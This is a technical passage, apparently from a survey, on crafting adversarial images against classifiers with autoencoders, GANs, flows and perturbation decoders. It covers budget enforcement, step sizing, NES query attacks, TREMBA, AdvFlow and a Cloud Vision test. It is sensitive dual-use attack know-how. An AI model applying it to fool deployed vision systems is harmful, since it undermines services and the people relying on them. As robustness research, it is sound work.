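An attacker can run into this problem even with familiar images. Behrmann and colleagues searched among inputs that differ from a training image by less than one pixel step and found some that the flow reconstructed badly. Keeping the affine flow's factors between 0.5 and 1 made it more stable, though it could still fail far from the training data. Residual Flow, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, never had an infinite error in their tests, but its mean error on CIFAR-10 was 0.029, several hundred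 times Glow's. *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) reports that conditional flows, which take a second input alongside the code, can produce artefacts even when both inputs are ordinary.

### Decoders that output a perturbation

Some decoders produce only a change, which the attacker adds to x. The original image never passes through the decoder, so there is no reconstruction error. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, points out that many networks trained to generate adversarial noise already have this structure, since they shrink the image to a small code and expand it into noise. Zheng argues that training such a network under a pixel limit produces a code with more spatial detail and less information about content than an ordinary VAE's.

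### How reconstruction error spends the budget

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMSE),

where RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and 20 dB more means an error ten times smaller.

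Shaar and colleagues measured the PSNR after encoding and decoding images without any attack. The result was 25.98 dB, which gives

RMSE = 10^(−25.98/20) ≈ 0.0502 ≈ 12.8/255.

Their ℓ∞ budget is 16/255, so the RMSE of the reconstruction is already 80% of the largest change permitted at any pixel, and the largest error must be at least as big as the RMSE. The starting image could still be within the budget if the errors were spread very evenly, but autoencoders tend to make larger errors at edges and in fine texture. If the errors followed a normal distribution with this RMSE, about 21% of the pixel values would exceed the budget before the first step.

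If no pixel changes by more than ε, the RMSE can't exceed ε either, so the PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀(ε). This minimum is 24.05 dB for a budget of 16/255 and 30.07 dB for 8/255. A reconstruction at 25.98 dB therefore exceeds the 8/255 budget, however its errors are distributed across pixels.

This problem has not arisen in the two-pixel example so far because the original lies in the decoder's range. Suppose the original is (0.5, 0.56) instead. The nearest image in the range is still (0.5, 0.5), from the code z = 0, so the second pixel starts 0.06 too low. The best feasible code is again 0.2, but the change from the original is now (0.1, −0.02), and the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.06.

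For an original of (0.5, 0.62), the starting image is already outside the budget. The best feasible code gives a loss of −0.06, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the image alone. But an error in the other direction can help the attacker. For an original of (0.5, 0.44), the code 0.2 gives a loss of 0.30, the most a pixel search can reach.

Reconstruction can change the classifier's output too. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) reports that a chest X-ray classifier often scored images lower after an autoencoder had reconstructed them, apparently because features behind the high scores had disappeared. In Shaar and colleagues' test, reconstruction without an attack had an average success rate of 10.2%. An attack's success rate should therefore be compared with the rate for reconstruction alone. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative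 models* uses classifier accuracy on reconstructed images as a baseline.

Zheng applies the same correction to image quality, measuring how much similarity the attack loses compared with the plain reconstruction. This is a reasonable way to compare two searches through the same VAE, but reconstruction error still counts against a pixel budget. One of Zheng's examples, described as almost imperceptible, has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.82, more than thirteen times a budget of 16/255.

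Attacks that run a diffusion model between the encoder and decoder add another source of error. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) encodes the X-ray, adds noise to the code, removes the noise that the diffusion model predicts, and returns the decoded image. That image includes the VAE's error and any error in the noise prediction. Zheng shows an image from a different diffusion attack in which denoising visibly altered a vegetable and erased a watermark.

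### Starting from the exact original

An attacker can first try to improve the starting code by reducing ‖g(z) − x‖, as in GAN inversion. This corrects the encoder's errors but can't recover details that the decoder can't produce.

Čermák and Adam avoid the problem by treating the decoded image as the original. For MNIST they decode random codes, and for ImageNet they encode real photographs and attack the reconstructions. The search then starts with no error, but as they acknowledge, the method can't perturb an arbitrary image. They also measure distances from the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is 12/255 away from the photograph at some pixel and the attack moves that pixel by another 8/255, the result may be 20/255 away from the photograph.

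The attacker can instead keep the original photograph and add only the difference between two decoded images:

x′ = x + g(z) − g(z₀).

At z = z₀ the two decoded images cancel and x′ equals x, so the starting point is always feasible. The formula can also be written as x′ = g(z) + (x − g(z₀)), where the fixed residual x − g(z₀) restores the detail lost in reconstruction. Because the residual is constant, the Jacobian is unchanged and the gradient passes back through the decoder as before. The attacker decodes z₀ once and stores the residual, so each step needs only one extra addition.

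With difference decoding, the code 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.60) for the two-pixel original (0.5, 0.56). The loss is 0.18 again, so the reconstruction error no longer reduces it.

The disadvantage is that the finished image may lie outside the decoder's range. In the example, when the first pixel is 0.6, the decoder can only output 0.54 for the second. This matters against a defence like Defense-GAN, and it weakens any claim that the decoder keeps the adversarial image realistic.

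Adding the residual can also push pixel values outside the valid range, which removes the guarantee of valid output that Čermák and Adam count as an advantage of their decoder. If a pixel is 0.98 in the original, 0.90 in the reconstruction and 0.97 in the new decoded image, the formula gives 1.05, so the attacker has to clip the result. If the search moves an edge, the residual still contains the correction for the edge's old position and may leave a faint outline there.

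Shaar and colleagues, Zheng and the 2026 chest X-ray attack all return the decoded image itself. *Latent Geometric Chords* is closer to difference decoding because it keeps the original image. Outside adversarial attacks, *SteganoGAN* (2019) describes a similar choice for a network that hides messages in pictures. The basic version outputs the whole picture, while the residual version adds the network's output to the original picture, so the network only has to learn the change. The residual version has to be trained this way, whereas difference decoding works with any existing decoder without retraining.

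### Setting the step size

The norm of the decoder's Jacobian, ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a short step in the code, measured in ℓ2. This factor varies with the starting code, and the decoder stretches steps in most directions by less. A step of fixed length can therefore change the input too little to matter from one starting code and reach the norm bound from another.

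A decoder can stretch some directions far more than others. Behrmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers built from invertible layers and measured how much the forward map stretched different directions. In an affine network stabilised with a small amount of the flow training objective, the factors ranged from 0.035 to 77. A decoder runs the map in reverse, so its factors would range from about 0.013 to 29, a ratio of roughly 2,200. A plain gradient step squares this ratio, to nearly five million. Without the stabilising term, the decoder's largest factor would be about 500 billion.

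VAE decoders have sensitive directions too. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) searches for small changes to the code that ruin the decoded image, including changes that push the image towards solid black. An adversarial attack maximises the classifier's loss rather than the damage to the image, but it can follow these directions if they raise the loss.

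Normalising the gradient fixes the length of the step in the code but not in pixels. Yüksel and colleagues step along the normalised gradient or its signs, which suits their purpose because their limit also applies to the code. With Adam at Shaar and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes each code number by about 0.1, for a total length of about 6.4 over 4,096 numbers, but the size of the change in pixels is still unknown.

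Some decoders have a guaranteed limit on how far a code step can move the output. *diffGHOST* (2026), a method for generating synthetic movement traces, uses the fact that a VAE decoder built from linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative values by zero) has a finite constant L such that a code step of length d moves the output by at most Ld. A step of length at most ε/L therefore moves the output by at most ε in ℓ2. The product of the layers' separate limits is an easily computed value for L, but it is usually far larger than the actual stretching at a given code, so the resulting steps would be very short. Behrmann and colleagues prove that affine coupling layers have no such constant.

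It is more practical to measure the stretching along the step that the attack is about to take. Behrmann and colleagues estimate ‖J‖ during training by moving a short distance in a random direction and dividing the change in output by that distance. A random direction can easily miss the most sensitive ones, so an attacker should use the direction of the planned step:

1. Choose the pixel change η wanted from one step, for example a tenth of ε.
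2. Compute the step direction v, then decode z + hv for a small h.
3. Divide the largest pixel change by h to get the stretching r, and set the step size to α = η/r.
4. Take the step, and halve it if the actual pixel change is much larger than η.

The decoder's curvature distorts the estimate if h is too large, and rounding errors distort it if h is too small. In the two-pixel example with η = 0.02, the most sensitive pixel at z = 0 has a slope of 0.5, so the step is 0.04. At z = 0.4, the second pixel's slope has reached 0.8, so the step shrinks to 0.025.

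The initial step size matters less in an attack that shortens bad steps. Čermák and Adam used a step size of 1 throughout and found the exact value unimportant, because their algorithm searches back along any step that breaks its constraint. Their constraint is that the image stays misclassified, but the same approach works with a pixel budget if the search starts from an image within that budget.

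Each measurement requires one more pass through the decoder, and decoding is already slow. Shaar and colleagues' attack took 38.14 seconds per image for 150 steps, or about 0.25 seconds per step, including the classifier's gradient over four random resizings. GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, took 0.53 seconds per image on the same type of processor.

The table compares the decoders by these properties. Every step also includes the classifier's own gradient, which the cost column leaves out.

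| Decoder | Exactness at the start | Size of the code | Cost per step | Suitable ways to enforce the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder or VAE, decoded image returned | approximate; the start may be infeasible | usually much smaller than the image | one pass forwards and back through the decoder | fixed or adaptive penalty, since there may be no feasible code to return to |
| Autoencoder or VAE, difference decoding | exact | same as above | same, plus one addition | clipping or rescaling the change; penalties also work |
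| GAN generator | approximate, after a search or a trained inverter | usually a few hundred numbers or fewer | one pass forwards and back through the generator | fixed or adaptive penalty |
| Normalizing flow | exact up to rounding, which can fail badly | same as the image | one pass forwards and back through a large network | clipping the decoded image and re-encoding it, with a check for numerical failure |
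| Perturbation decoder | exact when its output is zero | set by the designer | one pass forwards and back, often through a small network | limiting the output by construction |

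## Building the bound into the decoder's output

When a decoder outputs only a change to the image, the attacker can build the norm bound into its last layer, a technique usually called reparameterisation. The raw output passes through a function whose outputs all satisfy the bound, so every code z decodes to an image within it. The attacker can then search over z with any optimiser, without a constraint, projection or penalty.

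### Squashing functions for ℓ∞ and ℓ2

Let D(z) be the decoder's raw output, with one number u of any size for each pixel value. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at u = 0. The formula

δ = ε·tanh(D(z))

therefore keeps every change smaller than ε, but it doesn't keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. To respect both limits, the attacker squashes the output into the interval from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε):

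x′ = m + h·tanh(D(z)),

where m is the midpoint of the interval and h is half its width. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use an equivalent formula in a pixel attack.

Near black or white, a raw output of zero no longer returns the original image. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.98 has the interval from 0.88 to 1, so u = 0 gives 0.94. Adding a constant offset of 0.80 to this pixel's raw output restores the original value at u = 0, but a pixel at exactly 1 would need an infinite offset. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) keeps the offset finite by multiplying the rescaled pixel value by 0.999999 before inverting the tanh. The offset is then about 7.25, where the tanh is so flat that changes in the raw output barely change the pixel. Using ε·tanh(D(z)) and clipping the finished image to the valid range is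 simpler, and clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value.

For an ℓ2 budget, the function has to limit the length of the whole output rather than each pixel:

δ = ε·tanh(‖v‖₂)·v/‖v‖₂, with v = D(z),

and δ = 0 when v = 0. This keeps the direction of v and makes its length less than ε. The scale of v matters here. If each of the 150,528 outputs for a colour image has a size of about 1, ‖v‖₂ is about 388 and the tanh is flat from the start. Dividing v by the square root of the number of outputs prevents this.

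### The two-pixel example with a squashed output

In the two-pixel example, the original decoder changes the image by (0.5z, z²). Treating this change as the raw output gives

δ = (0.1·tanh(0.5z), 0.1·tanh(z²)).

| Code z | Raw output | Change δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.04) | (0.010, 0.004) | 0.018 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.046, 0.076) | 0.199 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (0.076, 0.100) | 0.276 |
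| 4 | (2, 16) | (0.096, 0.100) | 0.296 |

As z grows, the change approaches (0.1, 0.1) and the loss approaches 0.30, the most a pixel search can reach. The original decoder could reach only 0.18 within the budget. Squashing each pixel separately bends the decoder's range into a curve that ends at the image (0.6, 0.6), so the finished image, as with difference decoding, may be one that the original decoder could not produce.

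The useful codes are also much larger than before. At z = 0.2, the old optimum, the change is only a tenth of its previous size. Dividing the raw output by ε before the tanh leaves small changes almost as they were. With this scaling, z = 0.4 is enough to give a loss of 0.28.

Removing the constraint doesn't remove local maxima. Without that division, a search that starts below about z = −0.125 climbs to a local maximum near z = −1.47, where the loss is only 0.13.

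### Carlini and Wagner's change of variables

The idea comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the C&W attack for producing a chosen wrong label. The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. This guarantees valid pixel values but does not limit the distance from the original image, which the attack minimises in its objective instead. The ℓ∞ version with a fixed ε, as in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is a later adaptation.

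Carlini and Wagner wanted to avoid two problems with clipping. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum between steps. Clipping inside the objective gives a pixel far beyond its limit a gradient of zero, so the optimiser can't bring it back.

In their own comparison on MNIST, tanh had only a limited advantage. With their best objective and target classes of average difficulty, the mean ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping inside the objective and 3.41 with clipping after each step. All three methods succeeded every time.

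Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, combining the components of known attacks into 576 white-box attacks and evaluating them on seven datasets. On undefended models, 86 comparisons involving the change of variables were statistically significant, and it did worse in all of them. The gap was easy to see among ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST.

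The black background of an MNIST digit may explain part of that gap. In Carlini and Wagner's formula, a black pixel has a very large negative w, where tanh is almost flat, so a step in w hardly changes the pixel. The form ε·tanh(D(z)) avoids this problem because an unchanged pixel has u = 0, where tanh is steepest. The results therefore raise a concern about tanh in pixel attacks but don't directly test squashed decoders.

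### Saturation

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a raw output u is the pixel's gradient multiplied by ε(1 − tanh²(u)). The last factor shrinks quickly as the pixel approaches its limit:

| Raw output u | Share of the budget used | 1 − tanh²(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.071 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.00018 |

At u = 3, a pixel has about a hundredth of its original influence on the gradient and is called saturated. In a decoder search, a saturated pixel has almost no effect on how the code moves, but it can still change if the other pixels move the code in a direction that alters it. The radial ℓ2 function saturates less. At ‖v‖₂ = 3, it scales changes in length by 0.0099 but changes in direction by 0.33.

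The signs of saturation are a loss that stops rising, a code gradient close to zero and many pixels with |tanh(u)| above 0.99. A search that has succeeded looks the same, since the best perturbation often lies at the limits. The attacker can tell the two apart by checking the loss gradient with respect to the saturated pixels themselves. If it points past the limit, the pixels are where they should be. If it points back towards the middle for many of them, the search is stuck. PGD would move those pixels back at the next step, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

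Starting with small raw outputs helps, as does a small penalty on their squared size. A function that levels off more slowly than tanh, such as u/√(1 + u²), is less useful than it seems, because at 99.5% of the budget its slope is a tenth of tanh's.

Larger steps also help. Liu and Lyu used a step size of 1.0 on w, while the pixel attacks they compared it with used 0.007. Smaller steps weakened their attack, and steps above 1.0 brought no clear benefit. They also adapted the step size for each coordinate, as Adam does. Each coordinate of w controls one pixel in their attack, so adapting its step can compensate for that pixel's saturation. With a decoder, Adam rescales the steps on the code's coordinates, each of which usually affects many pixels, so it can't compensate for saturation in individual pixels. Liu and Lyu's attack transferred better than five others, but it also mixed regions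 of transformed copies of the image, so the gain can't be attributed to tanh.

Squashing can fail when the attacker applies it somewhere other than the output. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that tanh inside a feature space caused numerical instability. The paper's attack used Adam with clipped gradients instead.

### Natural evolution strategies

In a query attack, the attacker knows the decoder but can't pass a gradient back through the target model. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient from the target's output scores. Instead of the loss at one code z, NES considers the average loss over random codes ν drawn from a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation σ. The gradient of this average is

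∇E[L(ν)] = E[L(ν)·(ν − z)/σ²],

where L(ν) is the loss of the image decoded from ν. The right-hand side contains no derivative of L, so queries alone can estimate it. *AdvFlow* (2020), which describes a query attack that uses normalizing flows, calls this step the "log-likelihood trick".

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the noise in the estimate by drawing the samples in opposite pairs. With n random directions uᵢ, the estimate for a code search is

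ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [L(z + σuᵢ) − L(z − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

Each pair of queries measures how much the loss rises along one random direction, and the estimate sums the directions, each weighted by its rise. In the squashed two-pixel example at z = 1, a pair with σ = 0.1 and u = 1 gives losses of 0.217 and 0.176. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 0.206, and the true slope is 0.207.

The word "natural" refers to the natural gradient, which corrects the step for how the attacker parameterises the sampling distribution. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes the general algorithm, which uses the Fisher information matrix for this correction. If σ is fixed and equal in all directions, the correction only multiplies the gradient by a constant, so the attacks can leave it out.

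Ilyas and colleagues applied NES to pixels and fed the estimated gradient into PGD. With ε = 0.05, the attack made an ImageNet classifier assign the chosen wrong label to 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. It needs many queries because a few random directions give little information about a gradient with many entries. Twenty random perpendicular directions capture on average 20/n of the gradient's squared length, where n is the number of variables. That is 0.013% for 150,528 pixel values but 1.3% for a code of about 1,500 numbers.

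### TREMBA

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, combined a squashed decoder with NES in an attack called TREMBA. It has two stages:

1. The attacker trains an encoder and a decoder together so that ε·tanh(D(z)), added to the image, fools a source network whose weights the attacker has.
2. For each image, the attacker takes the encoder's code as the starting point and adjusts it with NES, using 20 queries to the target per step.

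The training loss compares the source network's score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label. The loss falls as the wrong label's score rises relative to the correct one's, until the wrong label leads by a margin κ, which Huang and Zhang set to 200. A margin this large probably pushes many pixels close to ±ε.

For ImageNet, they trained on 49,000 images and used an ensemble of VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet as the source model. They describe an encoder whose code has 1,568 numbers for a 224 × 224 image. For MNIST, the code has 98 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image. Because ε only multiplies the decoder's output, the attacker can change it without retraining. A decoder trained at ε = 0.03125 still outperformed the other attacks at 0.02 and 0.04.

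The table compares TREMBA with the same kind of search on pixels, starting from either the original image or a PGD example made on the source. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries. The budget is ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.03125 (about 8/255) elsewhere. The ordinary ImageNet attacks aim for the label "tench" (a fish), while the others accept any wrong label.

| Target | NES on pixels | NES on pixels from a PGD start | TREMBA |
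|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet1 | 97.88% / 4,380 | 98.65% / 2,113 | 98.00% / 1,064 |
| MNIST, ConvNet2 | 90.32% / 5,428 | 90.22% / 4,691 | 92.63% / 1,359 |
| MNIST, FCNet | 99.98% / 1,183 | 99.99% / 818 | 99.75% / 470 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 94.86% / 12,283 | 96.26% / 6,854 | 98.47% / 853 |
| ImageNet, ResNet34 | 93.89% / 14,418 | 95.97% / 8,737 | 96.38% / 1,206 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 95.65% / 12,538 | 96.59% / 8,627 | 98.50% / 1,124 |
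| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 97.76% / 10,276 | 98.04% / 9,375 | 99.16% / 1,210 |
| CIFAR-10, defended ResNeXt | 32.17% / 24,521 | 32.92% / 20,735 | 42.73% / 2,528 |
| ImageNet, defended ResNeXt-101 | 29.72% / 26,526 | 32.84% / 20,446 | 49.59% / 5,985 |

To compare attacks with different success rates, Huang and Zhang included a penalty in these averages. For each success an attack had fewer than the best attack, they counted an extra 50,000 queries, which was the query limit. Without the penalty, the ConvNet1 averages are about 740 queries for TREMBA and 4,020 for NES on pixels, so TREMBA's advantage is slightly larger.

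The source network for MNIST had the same architecture as ConvNet1, with different weights, which might have made ConvNet1 an easy target. But TREMBA also reduced the queries about fourfold on ConvNet2, which has a different architecture.

When any wrong label counted as a success on ImageNet, TREMBA averaged between 61 and 183 queries, compared with 872 to 1,255 for NES on pixels. For the defended models, Huang and Zhang also tried improving the starting code on the source network before sending any queries. This reduced the average number of queries from 5,985 to 4,771 on ImageNet but raised it from 2,528 to 4,994 on CIFAR-10.

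### How much the source network contributes

Unlike NES on pixels, TREMBA has a source network, a small code and a built-in bound. The small code alone does not explain the gain. AutoZOOM, which searches the code of an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images, reached the chosen ImageNet label for only 26% to 32% of images, and shrinking its code made its untargeted attack worse. However, AutoZOOM also used a different network design, so the comparison is not controlled.

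The source network contributes before the search begins. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA fooled VGG19 and MobileNetV2 on every ImageNet image with an average of 8 queries when any wrong label counted as success. Huang and Zhang counted one query when the starting point already worked, and each step of the search uses at least 20 queries. At least three in five images must therefore have needed no search, and for those images TREMBA was a transfer attack with a trained generator.

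Their test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, Cloud Vision, had similar results. TREMBA changed the top label for nine of ten images, using an average of 8 queries, while NES on pixels changed it for seven, using an average of 245. If TREMBA used 20 queries per step here too, at least six of its nine successes came from the encoder's first output.

A pixel search can also use the source network throughout the attack. Trans-P-RGF starts from a transferred example and uses the source's gradients to guide its queries. On VGG19 it needed 2,262 queries to reach the tench label, compared with 12,283 for NES and 853 for TREMBA. On MobileNetV2 it needed 10,048, almost as many as NES, partly because it failed more often. The source ensemble included VGG16, a close relative of VGG19, but no version of MobileNet. Source gradients therefore seem to help most when the target resembles a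 source model, while TREMBA's learned code also works on targets less similar to the source models.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the built-in bound. Isolating it would require a second decoder with the same architecture and source network but ordinary clipping in place of tanh. Without that test, the built-in bound is best regarded as a convenience that lets NES run without a projection, and the lower query counts are best attributed mainly to training on the source network.

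The query counts also don't include that training, which took 500 passes over the images. An attacker who wants particular wrong labels has to train a separate generator for each one.

### TREMBA in later evaluations

TREMBA dates from 2019–2020, and its ImageNet targets were convolutional networks of that period. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) includes it in a survey of 20 black-box attacks. The survey compiles published results and explains that results from different papers can be compared only if the papers make matching assumptions about the attacker.

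They class TREMBA as a score-based attack, which they describe as needing no knowledge of the training data and no substitute model. This description doesn't fit TREMBA, which needs source networks and tens of thousands of images before its first query. Its query counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of attacks that need neither.

The Square attack, published twelve days after TREMBA, is one of these. It changes square patches of pixels at random and keeps the changes that help. Both attacks needed fewer queries than the same earlier combinatorial pixel search, but the two papers tested different sets of networks, so their results don't establish which attack is more efficient, even before counting TREMBA's training.

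## Projecting the decoded input back inside the bound

Projection changes only the decoded images that break the bound, whereas squashing also alters those already within it. Under ℓ∞, projection clips each decoded pixel value into its permitted interval, as PGD does. PGD then updates the clipped pixels directly, but a code search updates the code z, so the attacker has to decide how the clipped image should affect z.

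### Where to apply the projection

The attacker can put the projection inside the loss and maximise L(Π(g(z))) over all codes z. The attacker then computes every loss value on an image that satisfies the bound. However, the decoder may not be able to produce the final image, because clipping changes each pixel independently.

It is simpler to search without the projection and apply it once at the end. The gradient then passes through the decoder as usual, but the search ranks codes by their images before projection, which are not the images the attacker will submit. The search may also stop as soon as g(z) fools the model, even if the model classifies the projected image correctly, so the attacker has to test the image again after projecting it.

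The attacker can also clip the decoded image after each step and encode the result:

z ← Enc( Π(g(z)) ).

Encoding the clipped image and starting the next step from that code is the closest equivalent of PGD, since the gradient never passes through the clip. With a normalizing flow, the code decodes to exactly the clipped image, apart from the numerical failures that Behrmann and colleagues found. With a VAE or GAN, each round adds reconstruction error, which can push the decoded image back outside the bound.

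Re-encoding can also change the label the classifier assigns, and an attacker who re-encodes after every step takes this risk each time. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) requires that an image keep its label after being encoded and decoded. It finds codes with a trained encoder rather than gradient search, because gradient search can overfit the image so badly that the attack fails.

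### The two-pixel example with projection

With the projection inside the loss, a search from z = 0 can pass the old limit of z = 0.2. The first pixel reaches its limit there, but the second can still change, so the loss continues to rise as 0.1 + 2z². At z ≈ 0.316 both pixels are at their limits, the loss is 0.30 and the gradient is zero. The loss equals that of the best pixel attack, but the projected image, (0.6, 0.6), is outside the decoder's range.

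To compare this with re-encoding, suppose a step reaches z = 0.4, where the decoder outputs (0.7, 0.66). The encoder returns the code whose decoded output is nearest to the encoder's input in ℓ2 distance.

| Correction | Code afterwards | Image | Loss | Within the bound? | In the decoder's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip only | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.30 | yes | no |
| Clip and re-encode once | 0.264 | (0.632, 0.570) | 0.27 | no | yes |
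| Clip and re-encode repeatedly | approaches 0.2 | approaches (0.6, 0.54) | approaches 0.18 | in the limit | yes |

One round of re-encoding leaves the first pixel 32% over the bound. Each further round removes more than half of the remaining excess in the code, so the process converges to the best feasible code. With a real decoder, repeating these rounds would require several passes through the encoder and decoder per attack step.

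In this example, clipping once at the end gives the same image as clipping inside the loss if the search moves right. But an unconstrained search that starts below z = −0.125 moves left. At z = −0.6 its unclipped loss is 0.42, which looks better than the 0.25 at z = 0.25, but clipping reduces these losses to 0.10 and 0.225 respectively, reversing their order.

### How clipping affects the gradient

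A clip has a slope of 1 between its limits and 0 beyond them. The gradient of the projected loss with respect to the code is therefore

JᵀM∇L,

where M is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each pixel value inside its limits and 0 for each one outside. At z = 0.25 in the example, the first pixel is over its limit, and the slope falls from 1.5 to 1.0 because only the second pixel contributes. When every pixel is over its limit, the gradient is zero and the search stalls.

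The stall at z ≈ 0.316 does no harm, because the loss can't go any higher. But a search that starts at z = −0.15 increases the loss by moving left and stalls at about −0.316, where the image is (0.4, 0.6) and the loss is only 0.10. The first pixel is at the wrong limit, and the gradient gives no indication of this.

In the MNIST comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, clipping inside the objective of a pixel attack increased the mean ℓ2 distance most for the hardest target labels, where it was 27% larger than with clipping after each step. A decoder search should stall completely less often, because the other pixels can still move the code and bring a clipped pixel back into range. However, the clipped pixels don't influence the direction in which the code moves.

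In a VAE search, reconstruction error may put many pixels outside the budget before the first step. Projection brings this starting image back within the budget, but those pixels contribute nothing to the first gradient. Difference decoding avoids this problem.

The ℓ2 projection is less damaging. If v is the decoded change and is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to εv/‖v‖₂, and the derivative is

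(ε/‖v‖₂)·(I − vvᵀ/‖v‖₂²).

Backpropagating through the projection removes the part of the gradient that points along the decoded change v and scales down the rest. If v is twice as long as the bound allows, the part perpendicular to v is halved, so the search can still turn the perturbation in a better direction.

### Ways around a stalled search

One remedy, called a straight-through gradient, is to clip the image when computing the loss but ignore the clip when computing the gradient. The code then moves along Jᵀ∇L, with ∇L evaluated at the clipped image.

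Whether the straight-through gradient helps depends on the decoder's slopes at the code where the search stalled. At z = −0.4 in the example, the straight-through slope is 0.5 + 4z = −1.1, so the search moves further left and the loss stays at 0.10. If the loss were 2δ₁ + δ₂, the slope would be 1 + 2z = 0.2. The search would then move back to the right and end at a loss of 0.30, while the exact gradient would leave the loss at −0.10.

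A straight-through gradient also keeps pushing the code outwards after the image has stopped changing. A small penalty on the distance from the starting code prevents this.

The other remedy is to estimate the slope from samples, as NES does. The average loss around a code can have a slope even when the loss at the code is flat, but the samples have to reach beyond the flat region. At z = −0.4, when the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, the losses on the right are mostly equal or lower, so the estimate points left. With a standard deviation of 0.5, enough samples land beyond 0.316 for the estimate to point right. At z = −2, samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 all have the same loss, so the estimate is zero.

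### AdvFlow

Query attacks can't use the target's gradient, so they lose little by putting the projection inside the loss. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*, searched a flow's codes this way. In each round, their attack decodes a set of random codes near the current one, projects the images and queries the target. It then averages the codes with the lowest losses and samples the next set around that average. Their follow-up, *AdvFlow*, replaces this selection step with NES.

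AdvFlow uses a flow trained only on clean images. Its loss is the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct label and the most likely wrong label, with a minimum of zero, so the attack minimises it:

1. Encode the original image to its code, z₀, and set a shift μ to small random values.
2. Draw 20 codes from a normal distribution with mean z₀ + μ and standard deviation 0.1.
3. Decode each code, project the image onto the norm bound and query the target.
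4. Rescale the 20 losses to mean 0 and variance 1, then use them to estimate the gradient and update μ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 500 times, then output the projected image decoded from z₀ + μ.

The comparison with NATTACK, an earlier attack, nearly isolates the effect of the representation. NATTACK runs almost the same search but uses a separate tanh for each pixel instead of the flow. Both attacks use 20 samples per round, the same step size and the same standard deviation, after tuning on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

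Before projection, AdvFlow's samples have a covariance of about σ²JJᵀ, where σ is the standard deviation of the codes and J is the flow's Jacobian. This Jacobian mixes pixels, so their changes are correlated, unlike in NATTACK, where the Jacobian is diagonal and pixels vary independently.

The projection can affect these samples as early as the first round. NATTACK's formula turns a standard deviation of 0.1 into about 12.8/255 for a mid-grey pixel. With a budget of 8/255, such a pixel exceeds its limit in about half of the samples.

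The table gives each attack's success rate and average number of queries at ε = 8/255, with at most 10,000 queries per image. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos. The defended models all use adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. "Free" and "Fast" are quicker versions of it, and "Rotation" adds the task of predicting how far an image has been rotated.

| Target | NATTACK | AdvFlow |
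|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 100% / 238 | 99.42% / 949 |
| CIFAR-10, Free | 38.97% / 875 | 41.21% / 422 |
| CIFAR-10, Fast | 36.90% / 973 | 40.22% / 437 |
| CIFAR-10, Rotation | 38.04% / 942 | 40.67% / 425 |
| SVHN, undefended | 98.76% / 409 | 90.31% / 1,572 |
| SVHN, Free | 50.28% / 903 | 50.76% / 693 |
| SVHN, Fast | 35.42% / 1,243 | 41.49% / 526 |
| SVHN, Rotation | 41.49% / 756 | 44.22% / 480 |

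AdvFlow does worse on the undefended models, but on the defended ones it succeeds slightly more often and, by a wider margin, needs fewer queries. The query averages cover only images on which all four attacks succeeded, so they leave out the harder images. Without that restriction, AdvFlow averaged between 881 and 964 queries on the defended CIFAR-10 models, about twice the figures in the table.

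Another of the four attacks, SimBA, takes steps along DCT directions. It needed fewer queries than AdvFlow on every SVHN model, but it succeeded less often on the defended ones.

On the defended CIFAR-10 models, white-box PGD with 100 steps succeeded on 46% to 48% of images. The selection-based version by Dolatabadi and colleagues succeeded on 40% to 41%, almost the same as AdvFlow, while NES on pixels succeeded on only 20% to 23%. AdvFlow's advantage over NES therefore doesn't depend on exactly how it updates the code.

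### Detectability and the effect of training the flow

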